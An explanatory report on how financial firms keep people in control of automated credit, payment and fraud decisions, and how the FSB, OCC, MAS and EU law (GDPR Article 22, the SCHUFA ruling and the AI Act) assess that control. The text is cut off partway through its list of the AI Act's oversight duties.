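# Human control over automated financial decisions and how regulators assess them

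## What does it mean for a person to control an automated financial decision?

Banks, insurers, brokers and payment firms use software to produce many of the outcomes that reach their customers, such as whether a loan is approved, whether a card payment goes through, what a policy costs and when an order goes to a stock exchange. An automated decision is any outcome of this kind, for a customer or a market, that software produces with or without a person's approval. American lenders began scoring loan applicants statistically in the 1950s. Many lenders now use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past cases, and some firms have begun to deploy AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal using tools such as payment systems.

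Regulators write the rules for these firms, and supervisors examine the firms and can require changes or impose penalties. Often one public authority does both jobs. Authorities want to know how much autonomy a system has, meaning how far it can act without a person's approval. Saying that a system is under "human control" doesn't answer that question precisely, because people can hold authority over the same system at several points, and a firm may have a person at one point and nobody at the others.

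### One loan, from data to appeal

Suppose a customer applies online for a car loan of £8,000. The lender collects the application form, a credit file and perhaps the customer's bank transactions. A model then uses these data to calculate a score, such as a 7% probability that the customer will fail to repay. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that several banks have built machine-learning models that approve or decline credit applications, particularly for cards and car loans. The FSB's guidance is not binding.

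To decide on a loan application, a lender needs a cut-off as well as a score, and choosing the cut-off is a business judgement. If the lender earns £600 on a loan that the customer repays and loses £5,400 on one that the customer does not, and p is the probability of default, the expected profit is 600 × (1 − p) − 5,400 × p. This is above zero only when p is below 10%. A lender that wanted every loan with a positive expected profit would set the cut-off at 10%. A more cautious credit committee might choose 8%, and would then refuse applicants between 8% and 10% whom the higher cut-off would have accepted.

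The software produces a decision by comparing the score with the cut-off. Other systems then pay out the money or close the application, and the customer receives a notice. In the United States, the notice must give the main reasons for a refusal. The customer may then ask the lender to reconsider.

People can hold authority at five points along this path. Before any application arrives, a committee sets the rule by choosing the data, the model and the cut-off. A loan officer may have to approve each case, or may see only the borderline ones, and can override the system by replacing its output with another decision. An analyst can monitor approvals, defaults and complaints and step in when the pattern looks wrong. Someone can have the power to stop the system, for example if a broken data feed starts recording every applicant's income as zero. After the notice has gone out, a member of staff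 can hear the appeal and reverse the refusal.

The loan officer can change one outcome after reading one file, while the committee can change thousands without reading any. So a lender could truthfully report that people control its credit decisions even if no person has ever looked at an individual application.

It also matters whether the software produces a score, a recommendation, a decision or an action. A score is an estimate, like the 7% above. A recommendation is a proposed outcome that changes nothing until somebody adopts it. A decision commits the firm to an outcome, and an action carries out the decision, for example by moving money out of an account, stopping a payment or sending an order to market. In one of the FSB's case studies, a medium-sized regional bank uses generative AI (software that produces text and other content) to extract figures from small businesses' documents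 and draft credit proposals. The tool cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes, and the bank's credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. The bank has therefore automated much of the reasoning that its approvers read, but they still decide whether to lend.

Another of the FSB's cases is harder to classify. A large international bank uses an AI agent to look for new patterns of fraud and propose rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB credits it with contributing to a fall of over 20% in fraud losses in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year. However, the bank processes millions of payments a day, and analysts who approve a rule do not approve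 each payment it later catches. Most payments have no person in the loop, so any claim about human control needs to specify which decisions a person controls.

### Six forms of oversight

The FSB listed six common forms of human oversight in its June 2026 consultation. Most of the examples in the table are the FSB's own. The human-in-command example comes from the FSB's separate advice on agents that handle customers' funds.

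| Form | What people do | Financial example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every output before it takes effect | A claims handler approves each health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | Keep control, with other software helping them to monitor | Staff respond to automated alerts about a model's performance |
| Human-on-the-loop | Let the system act by itself, watch, and step in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot handles routine queries and passes frustrated customers to staff |
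| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits | Managers require two people to authorise any agent's payment above a set value |
| Kill switch | Halt the system or reduce what it can do | A firm disables a trading algorithm |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and put wrong outcomes right | A customer who suspects bias appeals against a refused loan |

A firm can combine these forms of control, and probably would for the car loan. The committee that sets the cut-off is in command, the loan officer is in the loop, and the analyst is on the loop. The FSB says firms should choose based on the importance and risk of the use, the system's autonomy and complexity, and the law, which in some places requires a person to take part.

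Each form of control has a gap that follows from its design. The FSB gives a low-confidence output as an example of what would trigger a human on the loop to step in. A confident error would not set off this trigger, so the person watching relies partly on the software to learn which cases need attention. Contestability works only when customers suspect a mistake and complain, and they do not appeal against loans they should not have received. A kill switch is of limited use to a bank that must still process payments after turning off its fraud model, so the FSB's description covers a gradual handover from the system to staff as well as a complete shutdown.

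Requiring a person to approve every case is the strongest of the six for a single claim or loan, but its strength depends on the reviewer. The FSB calls oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and a loan officer with two minutes per file and a target to meet may lack at least one of those. The FSB advises firms to investigate when staff approve every recommendation from an agent without changes.

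AI agents make it harder for a person to approve decisions case by case, because one instruction can set off a long chain of steps. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants from regulated firms raised this point at meetings the Bank held in late 2025. They saw the rise of agents as a challenge to the whole idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits around outcomes.

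The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The June draft had suggested that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB removed that advice and warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A person directing an agent therefore may not be able to rely on it to understand what a vague instruction excludes, as a manager usually can with an employee.

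### Three reasons why nobody can say why

Control over a decision is less useful if the person who has it cannot tell why the system produced its output. A system is opaque when an outsider cannot tell this. Opacity has three sources that are easily confused: complexity, commercial secrecy and missing records.

Suppose the lender refuses a customer with a score of 11%, and the customer asks why. The lender may own the model and hold all the data but still be unable to give a plain answer because of the model's complexity: the score came from hundreds of small, interacting calculations. Participants at the Bank of England's meetings said the traditional emphasis on understanding a model's inner workings was untenable or not fully effective for increasingly complex AI.

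A lender may be unable to explain a decision because it bought the model from a vendor that will not disclose how it works, even if the vendor could explain it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among members of an advisory group about firms' limited view of how outside models are designed and their limited control over updates, which vendors often make at short notice. In British survey data, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, against 24% for third-party systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). For third-party systems that firms rated as highly material, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

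The third possibility is that the model is simple and the lender's own, but the lender has since changed it and kept neither the old version nor the data used for the decision, so nobody can run the case again. With agents, more information can be lost, because the steps leading to the outcome matter as well as the outcome. The FSB therefore suggests that firms record the reasoning at each point where an agent decides something by itself, the data and tools it used, and the final result.

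Distinguishing secrecy, missing records and model complexity is useful because they have different remedies. A better contract can reduce secrecy and better storage can prevent missing records, but neither makes a complex model simpler. A single refusal can involve all three problems.

### What a supervisor does, and what it sees

A supervisor's work on automated decisions takes four main forms. It issues guidance. For example, The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, announced a set of good and poor practices from its testing with firms that year. A supervisor also examines firms by requesting documents, interviewing managers and going through samples of cases. It reviews validation, the independent checking that a model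 is soundly built and performs as intended, usually by reading the work of the firm's own validators and questioning them about it. Finally, it enforces rules by ordering changes, restricting a firm's business or imposing fines. In almost all of this work, the supervisor sees the firm's evidence about a decision but does not watch a person or system make it. Examination generally comes after the event, and supervisors have little choice, because a single bank may handle millions of payments in a day and the FCA alone expects some 60,000 firms to enter its remit for anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028.

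The way a firm divides authority over decisions matters to people outside it because it affects what evidence they can examine. If a loan officer approves each case, a supervisor can ask for the officer's name and notes. If a committee sets a cut-off score and software applies it, the only records may be the minutes of one meeting and a large table of scores. If a human is "on the loop", monitoring the system and able to intervene, the firm can provide a log of alerts and interventions, but an empty log could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody was watching.

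The FCA's recent publications make firms responsible for producing such evidence. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says the FCA will expect firms to be able to explain who oversees AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable, and that its expectations are likely to rise with the models' autonomy. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that, in later guidance on agents, the FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, the risks, and the controls those risks require.

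Some authorities want to test banks' models themselves and see which factors influenced a decision. In Project Noor, the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, is working with authorities from Hong Kong, Britain and Saudi Arabia on prototype tools that would let supervisors do this. Many supervisors are far from doing so. Private Banker International reported that 48% of the 130 authorities in a University of Cambridge survey were still exploring AI or not engaged with it at all.

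### How much firms have handed over

The best series of figures comes from Britain, where the Bank of England and the FCA survey firms together. Their third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (November 2024), is now dated but remains a useful baseline. Of the 118 firms it covered, 75% used AI, as Finextra reported in *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Firms used some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses. They classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous, with people still handling critical or ambiguous decisions, and only 2% of all AI uses as fully autonomous. Just 34% of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly understood it.

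The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), followed on 26 October and found that 86% of 196 firms used AI. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the answers from a smaller group of 105 that were asked about agents. About 80% had deployed agents and the same share used them to support decisions, while 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and complete actions with limited human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

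The 2% figure for 2024 is a share of AI uses, while the 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms. The mix of respondents also differed, so the matching figures do not show that nothing changed. The agent figures also exclude ordinary credit models that compare a score with a cut-off. These models are not agents because they do not plan, but they can refuse a customer without any person taking part. The low number of firms that let agents approve customer outcomes therefore says little about how many loans software already decides.

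Figures from elsewhere vary widely. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and authorities in 151 jurisdictions between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It found that 52% of financial firms were experimenting with agents, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). In Hong Kong, a survey from January to July 2026 found that 13% of institutions used agents and another 56% planned to, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, estimated that 62% of financial firms had agents and that 93% of those firms allowed them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all firms, against 2% with broad autonomy in Britain.

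Differences between the samples may explain part of that gap, but different meanings of "autonomy" probably explain more. If an agent that acts within predefined rules counts as autonomous, the British figure is at least 46%. To compare firms, a supervisor has to ask which actions a system can take before anyone approves them and who monitors it afterwards. The British survey is not reassuring about monitoring. Lewis Silkin noted that firms widely reported human approval and review before deployment, but according to DIGIT, only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic review of systems already in use.

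## How does a system's autonomy change a supervisor's assessment?

A large bank may use AI in more places than its supervisor has time to examine, so examiners need a way to decide which uses deserve the most attention. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for making that choice. The bulletin announcing it, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is named after the term US federal agencies have used for artificial intelligence since an executive order of September 2026. The framework covers drafting software for office staff as well as agents that move money.

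### What the OCC told its examiners

Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the framework applies to examinations of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. It mainly covers generative AI and AI agents. The federal banking agencies had excluded both technologies when they revised their guidance on model risk management (a bank's rules for building, validating, monitoring and retiring models) in April 2026. That guidance still covers conventional models, such as one that scores applicants for car loans.

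The OCC suggests that a system's risk may depend on its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" to it (roughly, the power to act that a bank has handed over) and the degree of human oversight, rather than on its technical sophistication. For example, what the OCC calls a simple rules-based agent could present more risk, if it can initiate transactions, than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. Where the consequences are greater, a bank may need tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

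The OCC groups the framework's 16 components under six pillars. For an agent that pays a bank's suppliers, purpose covers which payments the agent may make, and risk covers the consequences of a wrong one. Control covers the safeguards against unauthorised payments, and oversight covers who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it. Resilience is the bank's ability to contain a failure, correct it and keep paying suppliers in the meantime. Assurance is the evidence from testing, records and audits that the controls still work.

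The framework does not bind banks. The OCC says it has set no new requirements and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points to its permissive wording, which says that a bank "may" document one thing or "could" consider another. Examiners also should not treat SI as a separate category of risk. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, that is an operational failure, as it would be if a clerk had done it.

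### Four systems and seven factors

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors in the OCC's method for ranking individual uses of AI: the consequences of the decision, its reversibility, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance, which includes whether the bank built or bought the system. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that OCC examiners may consider whether a bank can trace an output to reasons adequate for the notice the law requires it to send to a refused applicant.

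The method leads to four tiers. The table paraphrases the profiles and examples that Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces.

| Tier | Typical profile | The OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with full or partial autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; large impact on customers or money | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of payments held for suspected fraud; market access |
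| 2: High | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision; a person monitors it and can step in; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers; handling of money-laundering alerts; code assistance that changes internal code or data access |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; limited sensitive data; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; help with research |
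| 4: Low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; people in full control | Internal productivity tools; general code assistance; answers to employees' questions |

Suppose a bank has four systems. The first is a large language model, bought from a vendor, that helps staff word internal procedures and has no access to customer data. The second, also from a vendor, reads loan applicants' documents and recommends an outcome to a loan officer, who decides. The third is the bank's own model, which accepts or refuses credit card applications within seconds. The fourth is a short program the bank's staff wrote to pay a supplier whenever an invoice is below $10,000 and matches a purchase order.

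The next table scores each system from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk) on the seven factors. The OCC supplies the tiers in the bottom row but no scores, so the numbers are only illustrative.

| Factor | Drafting tool | Assisted underwriting | Real-time credit decisions | Payment program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of the decision | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Difficulty of reversal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
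| Customer or financial impact | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Data sensitivity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Difficulty of explanation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Provenance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.7** | **3.0** | **3.3** | **2.9** |
| **The OCC's tier for such a use** | **4** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

The drafting tool is by far the most sophisticated of the four and the hardest to explain, but it belongs in the lowest tier because a mistake in every document would waste little more than the staff's time, provided they read the drafts. The payment program has rules simple enough for anyone to read, but its errors can be far more serious. Suppose it makes 5,000 payments an hour, averaging $2,000 each, and somebody loads a corrupted file of suppliers' account numbers. The program will follow its rules perfectly and send $10 million an hour to the wrong accounts. If an employee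 notices after half an hour, $5 million will already have left the bank. Being able to explain the error will help the bank trace the money, but it would not have stopped the payments.

The averages also show why the factors are difficult to combine. A bank that averaged them would reverse the OCC's order and rank assisted underwriting above the payment program, because the program's clarity and in-house origin offset its power to move money. A bank that used each system's highest score would rate all four systems a 4, including the drafting tool. The OCC avoids both results by leaving the weighting to judgement, and the National Law Review notes that the framework has no mandatory scoring formula. The drawback is that two examiners, or two banks, could reasonably put the same system in different tiers.

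A system's tier can also change when its technology does not. If the bank lets the drafting tool send its text straight to customers, the tool starts to resemble the OCC's Tier 2 example of agent-initiated messages, although the model is the same. Code assistance appears in both Tier 2 and Tier 4 for this reason. Crowell & Moring advise banks to classify a coding assistant by its permissions and its possible effect on live systems, regardless of its label. An examiner who reviewed only the model would miss the change, so the list of what each system may do is at least as important as the list of models.

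### What the examiner asks for as autonomy rises

The OCC doesn't assign fixed controls to each tier, but its components suggest how an examination might become more thorough at higher tiers. For a low-risk drafting tool, an examiner might need little more than an inventory entry listing the tool's owner, provider and permissions, and proof that it cannot access customer data.

An agent that can act needs a much more exact statement of purpose. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state the boundaries "in terms that can be tested". "Helps with accounts payable" is too vague to test, but an examiner could test "Pays approved suppliers' invoices below $10,000 that match a purchase order, and passes all others to the payments team" by comparing each payment in the log with the limit. The OCC says that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when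 the result looks reasonable, so the bank may have one if this agent pays a genuine invoice for $12,000.

If a person approves each case, examiners may consider whether the reviewer has the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or change an output, and may look for records of approvals and overrides. If a person only monitors the system, the OCC's definition requires active monitoring and a "practical ability to intervene", which depends on timing. A bank could show how long its staff take to notice a problem and stop a payment program, and how much money the program could send in that time. With real-time credit decisions, nobody can review a refusal before the applicant sees it, so the examiner has to rely more on the limits the bank set beforehand and its ability to correct mistakes afterwards.

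Possible limits on agents include minimal access to other systems, caps on the rate of activity, and circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when something crosses a threshold. In the example of the corrupted supplier file, a cap of $1 million an hour would have stopped the payments after six minutes, even if nobody had noticed the error. The OCC also asks examiners to consider failures in which a system keeps running but does the wrong thing, which ordinary continuity plans may overlook. An alarm that sounds only when software crashes would not have gone off as the $5 million went out. After such a failure, the bank may need to find everyone affected, assess the harm to each, and have someone independent check that it has put things right.

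Testing also becomes more demanding. A bank can validate a conventional model once and learn a good deal about how it will behave next month. Generative systems can give different answers to the same question, and vendors may change them after the bank finishes testing, so the OCC suggests adapting both how and how often banks test them. Possible methods include feeding the system hostile inputs, having a team try to make it misbehave, and using one language model to grade another's answers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

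Finding rare errors requires large tests. If an agent gets one payment in 10,000 wrong, independently of the others, a test of 1,000 payments has about a 90% chance of finding no errors. A bank would need to test about 30,000 payments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 5,000 payments an hour, that agent would make a mistake every two hours on average. An employee who approves each payment could, in principle, catch errors that the test missed. Without that employee, the bank relies more on the test, the limits and the monitoring.

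A customer may use a software agent to move money, and the bank can't put its own employee in charge of that agent. Crowell & Moring suggest that banks consider how they identify such agents, establish what authority each one has, limit its transactions and cut off its access. In these cases, the examiner assesses the bank's safeguards for dealing with the agent, because the bank does not control the agent itself.

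### How other authorities weigh autonomy

The idea of matching scrutiny to the stakes predates AI agents. In 2021, Jermy Prenio and Jeffery Yong of the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors, compared the AI guidance that financial authorities had begun to issue. Their paper, *Humans keeping AI in check*, found that the principles largely resembled those for traditional models but put more emphasis on human responsibility. Prenio and Yong argued for treating AI models differently depending on the risks they posed to customers and to firms' soundness.

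The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) June 2026 draft advises choosing a form of oversight based on similar factors: materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. Materiality is how important the use is to the firm's viability, critical operations and legal obligations, while risk concerns the features that could cause harm. The FSB separates them because an agent with a trivial job may still have access to a lot of sensitive data. An examiner who ranked systems only by their importance to the business would put an agent that files documents near the bottom, even if it could open every customer's record.

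The FSB counts complexity as a separate factor, whereas the OCC plays down technical sophistication. Their approaches partly overlap, because the OCC considers explainability, which complexity often reduces. They could still assess the payment program differently. The program is both simple and explainable, which gives a bank two reasons to be less concerned about it under the FSB's list but only one under the OCC's. The FSB does not say how to weigh those reasons against the program's autonomy.

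The guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued on 7 October 2026 have a wider reach, applying to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Unlike the OCC's framework, they set out what the supervisor expects of firms. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that firms must weigh the autonomy they have granted AI and the potential consequences of poor performance. MAS expects stricter scrutiny of AI for credit decisions and insurance underwriting. Basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, are enough when poor performance is unlikely to do material harm.

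MAS's examples of these low-risk uses are proofreading emails, summarising internal meetings and designing marketing materials. The last example is a little surprising because the OCC's framework names marketing among the areas where inaccurate output could break consumer law. The difference may depend on whether an employee checks the advertisement before customers see it.

Firms in Singapore have until 7 October 2027 to meet the first expectations in the MAS guidelines, which include an inventory of AI uses and the ability to assess their risks. The expectations most relevant to agents, on testing, monitoring and human control, apply a year later, so firms could deploy agents before then. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

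Hong Kong's authorities have tied human review to particular uses. In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of deploying customer-facing generative AI. That November, the Securities and Futures Commission classed the use of language models for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk, and called for a person to check the facts in the output before it reached the user. Rules like these leave firms less room to argue about scores, but someone has to decide when the early stage ends, and a list of uses can fall behind what firms are doing.

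Authorities accept substantial automation in some areas. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, banks may use automated models in credit decisions, but they should understand the models and maintain overrides, escalation procedures and quantitative limits. The FSB accepts that a bank may prefer a less explainable model for detecting fraud if it predicts better, but thinks credit and insurance decisions may warrant more explanation. The OCC's tiers also distinguish between actions within fraud control. The Tier 1 example is releasing a held payment, with no mention of placing the hold. One likely reason is that a bank may never recover money it releases to a fraudster, whereas it can lift a mistaken hold, though the delay may harm the customer.

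### When a bank claims that a person is in charge

Assisted underwriting and real-time credit decisions could use the same model. The main difference is that assisted underwriting involves a loan officer, which moves the system from Tier 1 to Tier 2. A bank might even argue for Tier 3 because its profile includes mandatory human approval, but that profile also includes data of limited sensitivity, and an applicant's bank records are sensitive. Banks therefore have an incentive to describe a process as human-reviewed, regardless of what the reviewer does.

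Using human oversight to set the tier also creates a circular problem, because a bank's claim of human review could lower the tier and lead to an examination too light to test the claim. The FSB's draft offers a way around this by having firms assess inherent risk, before any safeguards, and then the residual risk with safeguards in place. An examiner using this approach would first rate the underwriting system as if there were no loan officer, and count the officer's review only after seeing evidence of it.

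The OCC warns against reducing a person's role to "a nominal click", and Crowell & Moring conclude that banks may need to provide evidence of the oversight on which their risk assessments rely. They also suggest asking whether the AI merely assists an employee or effectively determines the outcome. In a related criticism, Shankar S, who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, argued that all 12 of its proposed practices describe what a firm should have in place without defining when the firm can show that its governance operated at the time of a particular decision. For example, an organisation chart could show that a firm has a reviewer without showing that the reviewer examined a particular decision.

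Even when tiers are accurate, systems in the same tier can fail in different ways. In the early 2000s, the market and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as similarly safe, whether it was corporate debt or a slice of a pool of mortgage securities (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). Tier 1 similarly includes both payment agents and credit decisions. A faulty payment agent can lose millions in minutes, and somebody will probably notice the same day, but a faulty credit model may turn away good applicants for years without producing any visible loss. The same emergency stop would therefore not work equally well for both.

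The tiers also apply to each use separately. A bank might have 50 moderate-risk tools that run on one vendor's model, and a bad update could disrupt all of them at once. The OCC mentions interdependencies and reports on concentrations, but it says banks have no obligation to add up their SI risks.

### What the examiner can require

An OCC examiner who finds a weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank must address. An OCC rule bars examiners from issuing one merely because a bank has not followed guidance, though they can cite guidance as an example of sound practice. New standards that took effect on 2 November 2026, two days before the framework came out, restrict these findings further. Crowell & Moring explains that an examiner now needs either an actual violation of a banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material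 financial risk. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, said the standards would shift examiners' attention away from concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

This fits awkwardly with a framework that draws much of its evidence from purpose statements, approval records and logs. When the agent paid a genuine $12,000 invoice despite its $10,000 limit, it broke no law and lost no money. The examiner can raise the matter with the bank, but a formal finding would require showing that the weak control created a material financial risk. That may be possible if the agent could also have paid $12 million. If the real-time credit system gives refused applicants the wrong reasons, the bank may have broken the law, and the examiner may have grounds for a finding even if the sums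 are small. A system's autonomy can lead an examiner to look more closely, but the power to demand a change still depends on a breach of the law or a material financial risk.

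## When does the law require a person to take part?

Making a credit decision without human involvement can break the law in the European Union but generally does not in the United States. Suppose a lender's software recommends an outcome on 10,000 loan applications a month. A single clerk must approve each recommendation before it takes effect, and leaves 99% of them unchanged. Whether the clerk's review satisfies the law depends on where the lender operates, which law applies, and sometimes who calculated the credit score.

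### A prohibition with three exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which inspired a similar but little-used rule in the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

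A firm may still let software decide alone when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore does not always require a person to take part before the decision is made. A lender that qualifies for an exception can refuse an applicant within seconds, as long as somebody will review the case afterwards if the applicant asks.

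The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as health information. Even when an exception applies, a firm can base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A life insurer that wanted software to price policies from medical histories would have to meet this condition as well as qualify for an exception.

Lenders most naturally rely on the contract exception, but its scope is disputed. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said automation is not "necessary" if the firm has an effective, less intrusive way to reach the same goal. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting firms use the exception even when a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited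 exceptions. Member states' governments seem to have had doubts too, since an early compromise text appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Talks with the European Parliament will start only once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two sides agree.

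The word "solely" suggests that a firm could easily avoid the prohibition by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), written before the EU's highest court had ruled on Article 22, called it debatable how far the article applied to largely automated decisions.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

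The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 for the first time on 7 December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other firms.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it treated the factors it used and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative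 court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself count as an automated decision.

The CJEU considered each condition in Article 22. There must be a decision, and the judges found this concept broad enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling. The decision must also significantly affect the person. Here, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

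Under this reading, the score can itself be a decision, so the question is whether anyone took part in producing it, and nobody at SCHUFA did. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, a bank employee's involvement might take the whole process outside Article 22. That involvement is still relevant, but mainly as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

The CJEU also reasoned that, under the narrower reading, an applicant could not have asked SCHUFA for the logic behind an automated decision, because SCHUFA would not have made one. The bank might have owed the applicant that information but would generally not have had it. The judges saw a risk that firms could get around Article 22 by splitting the work between two companies. They also held that the article is in principle a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it, so an authority need not wait for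 a customer to object.

The ruling did not ban credit scores. The exceptions still apply, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception (CJEU press release: *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). National law matters a great deal to credit agencies because they usually have no contract with the loan applicant, so they will find the contract exception harder to use than a bank would.

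The judgment's implications are less clear for a bank that calculates its own scores. Such a bank holds all the information, so an applicant cannot be sent back and forth between two companies, and the argument about circumvention is weaker. But a bank's own score can determine the outcome just as much as SCHUFA's. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner discussed the judgment's consequences for AI more generally on the day it was issued, comparing credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for a decision. The CJEU did not say what percentage of refusals would amount to "almost all".

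### The AI Act's duty of effective oversight

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases its rules on human involvement on the type of AI system and its use. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Loans to companies and motor insurance are not on the list. A firm can sometimes avoid the high-risk classification by showing that its system only performs a preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scoring does.

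Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do several things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
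- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case;
- interrupt the system safely.

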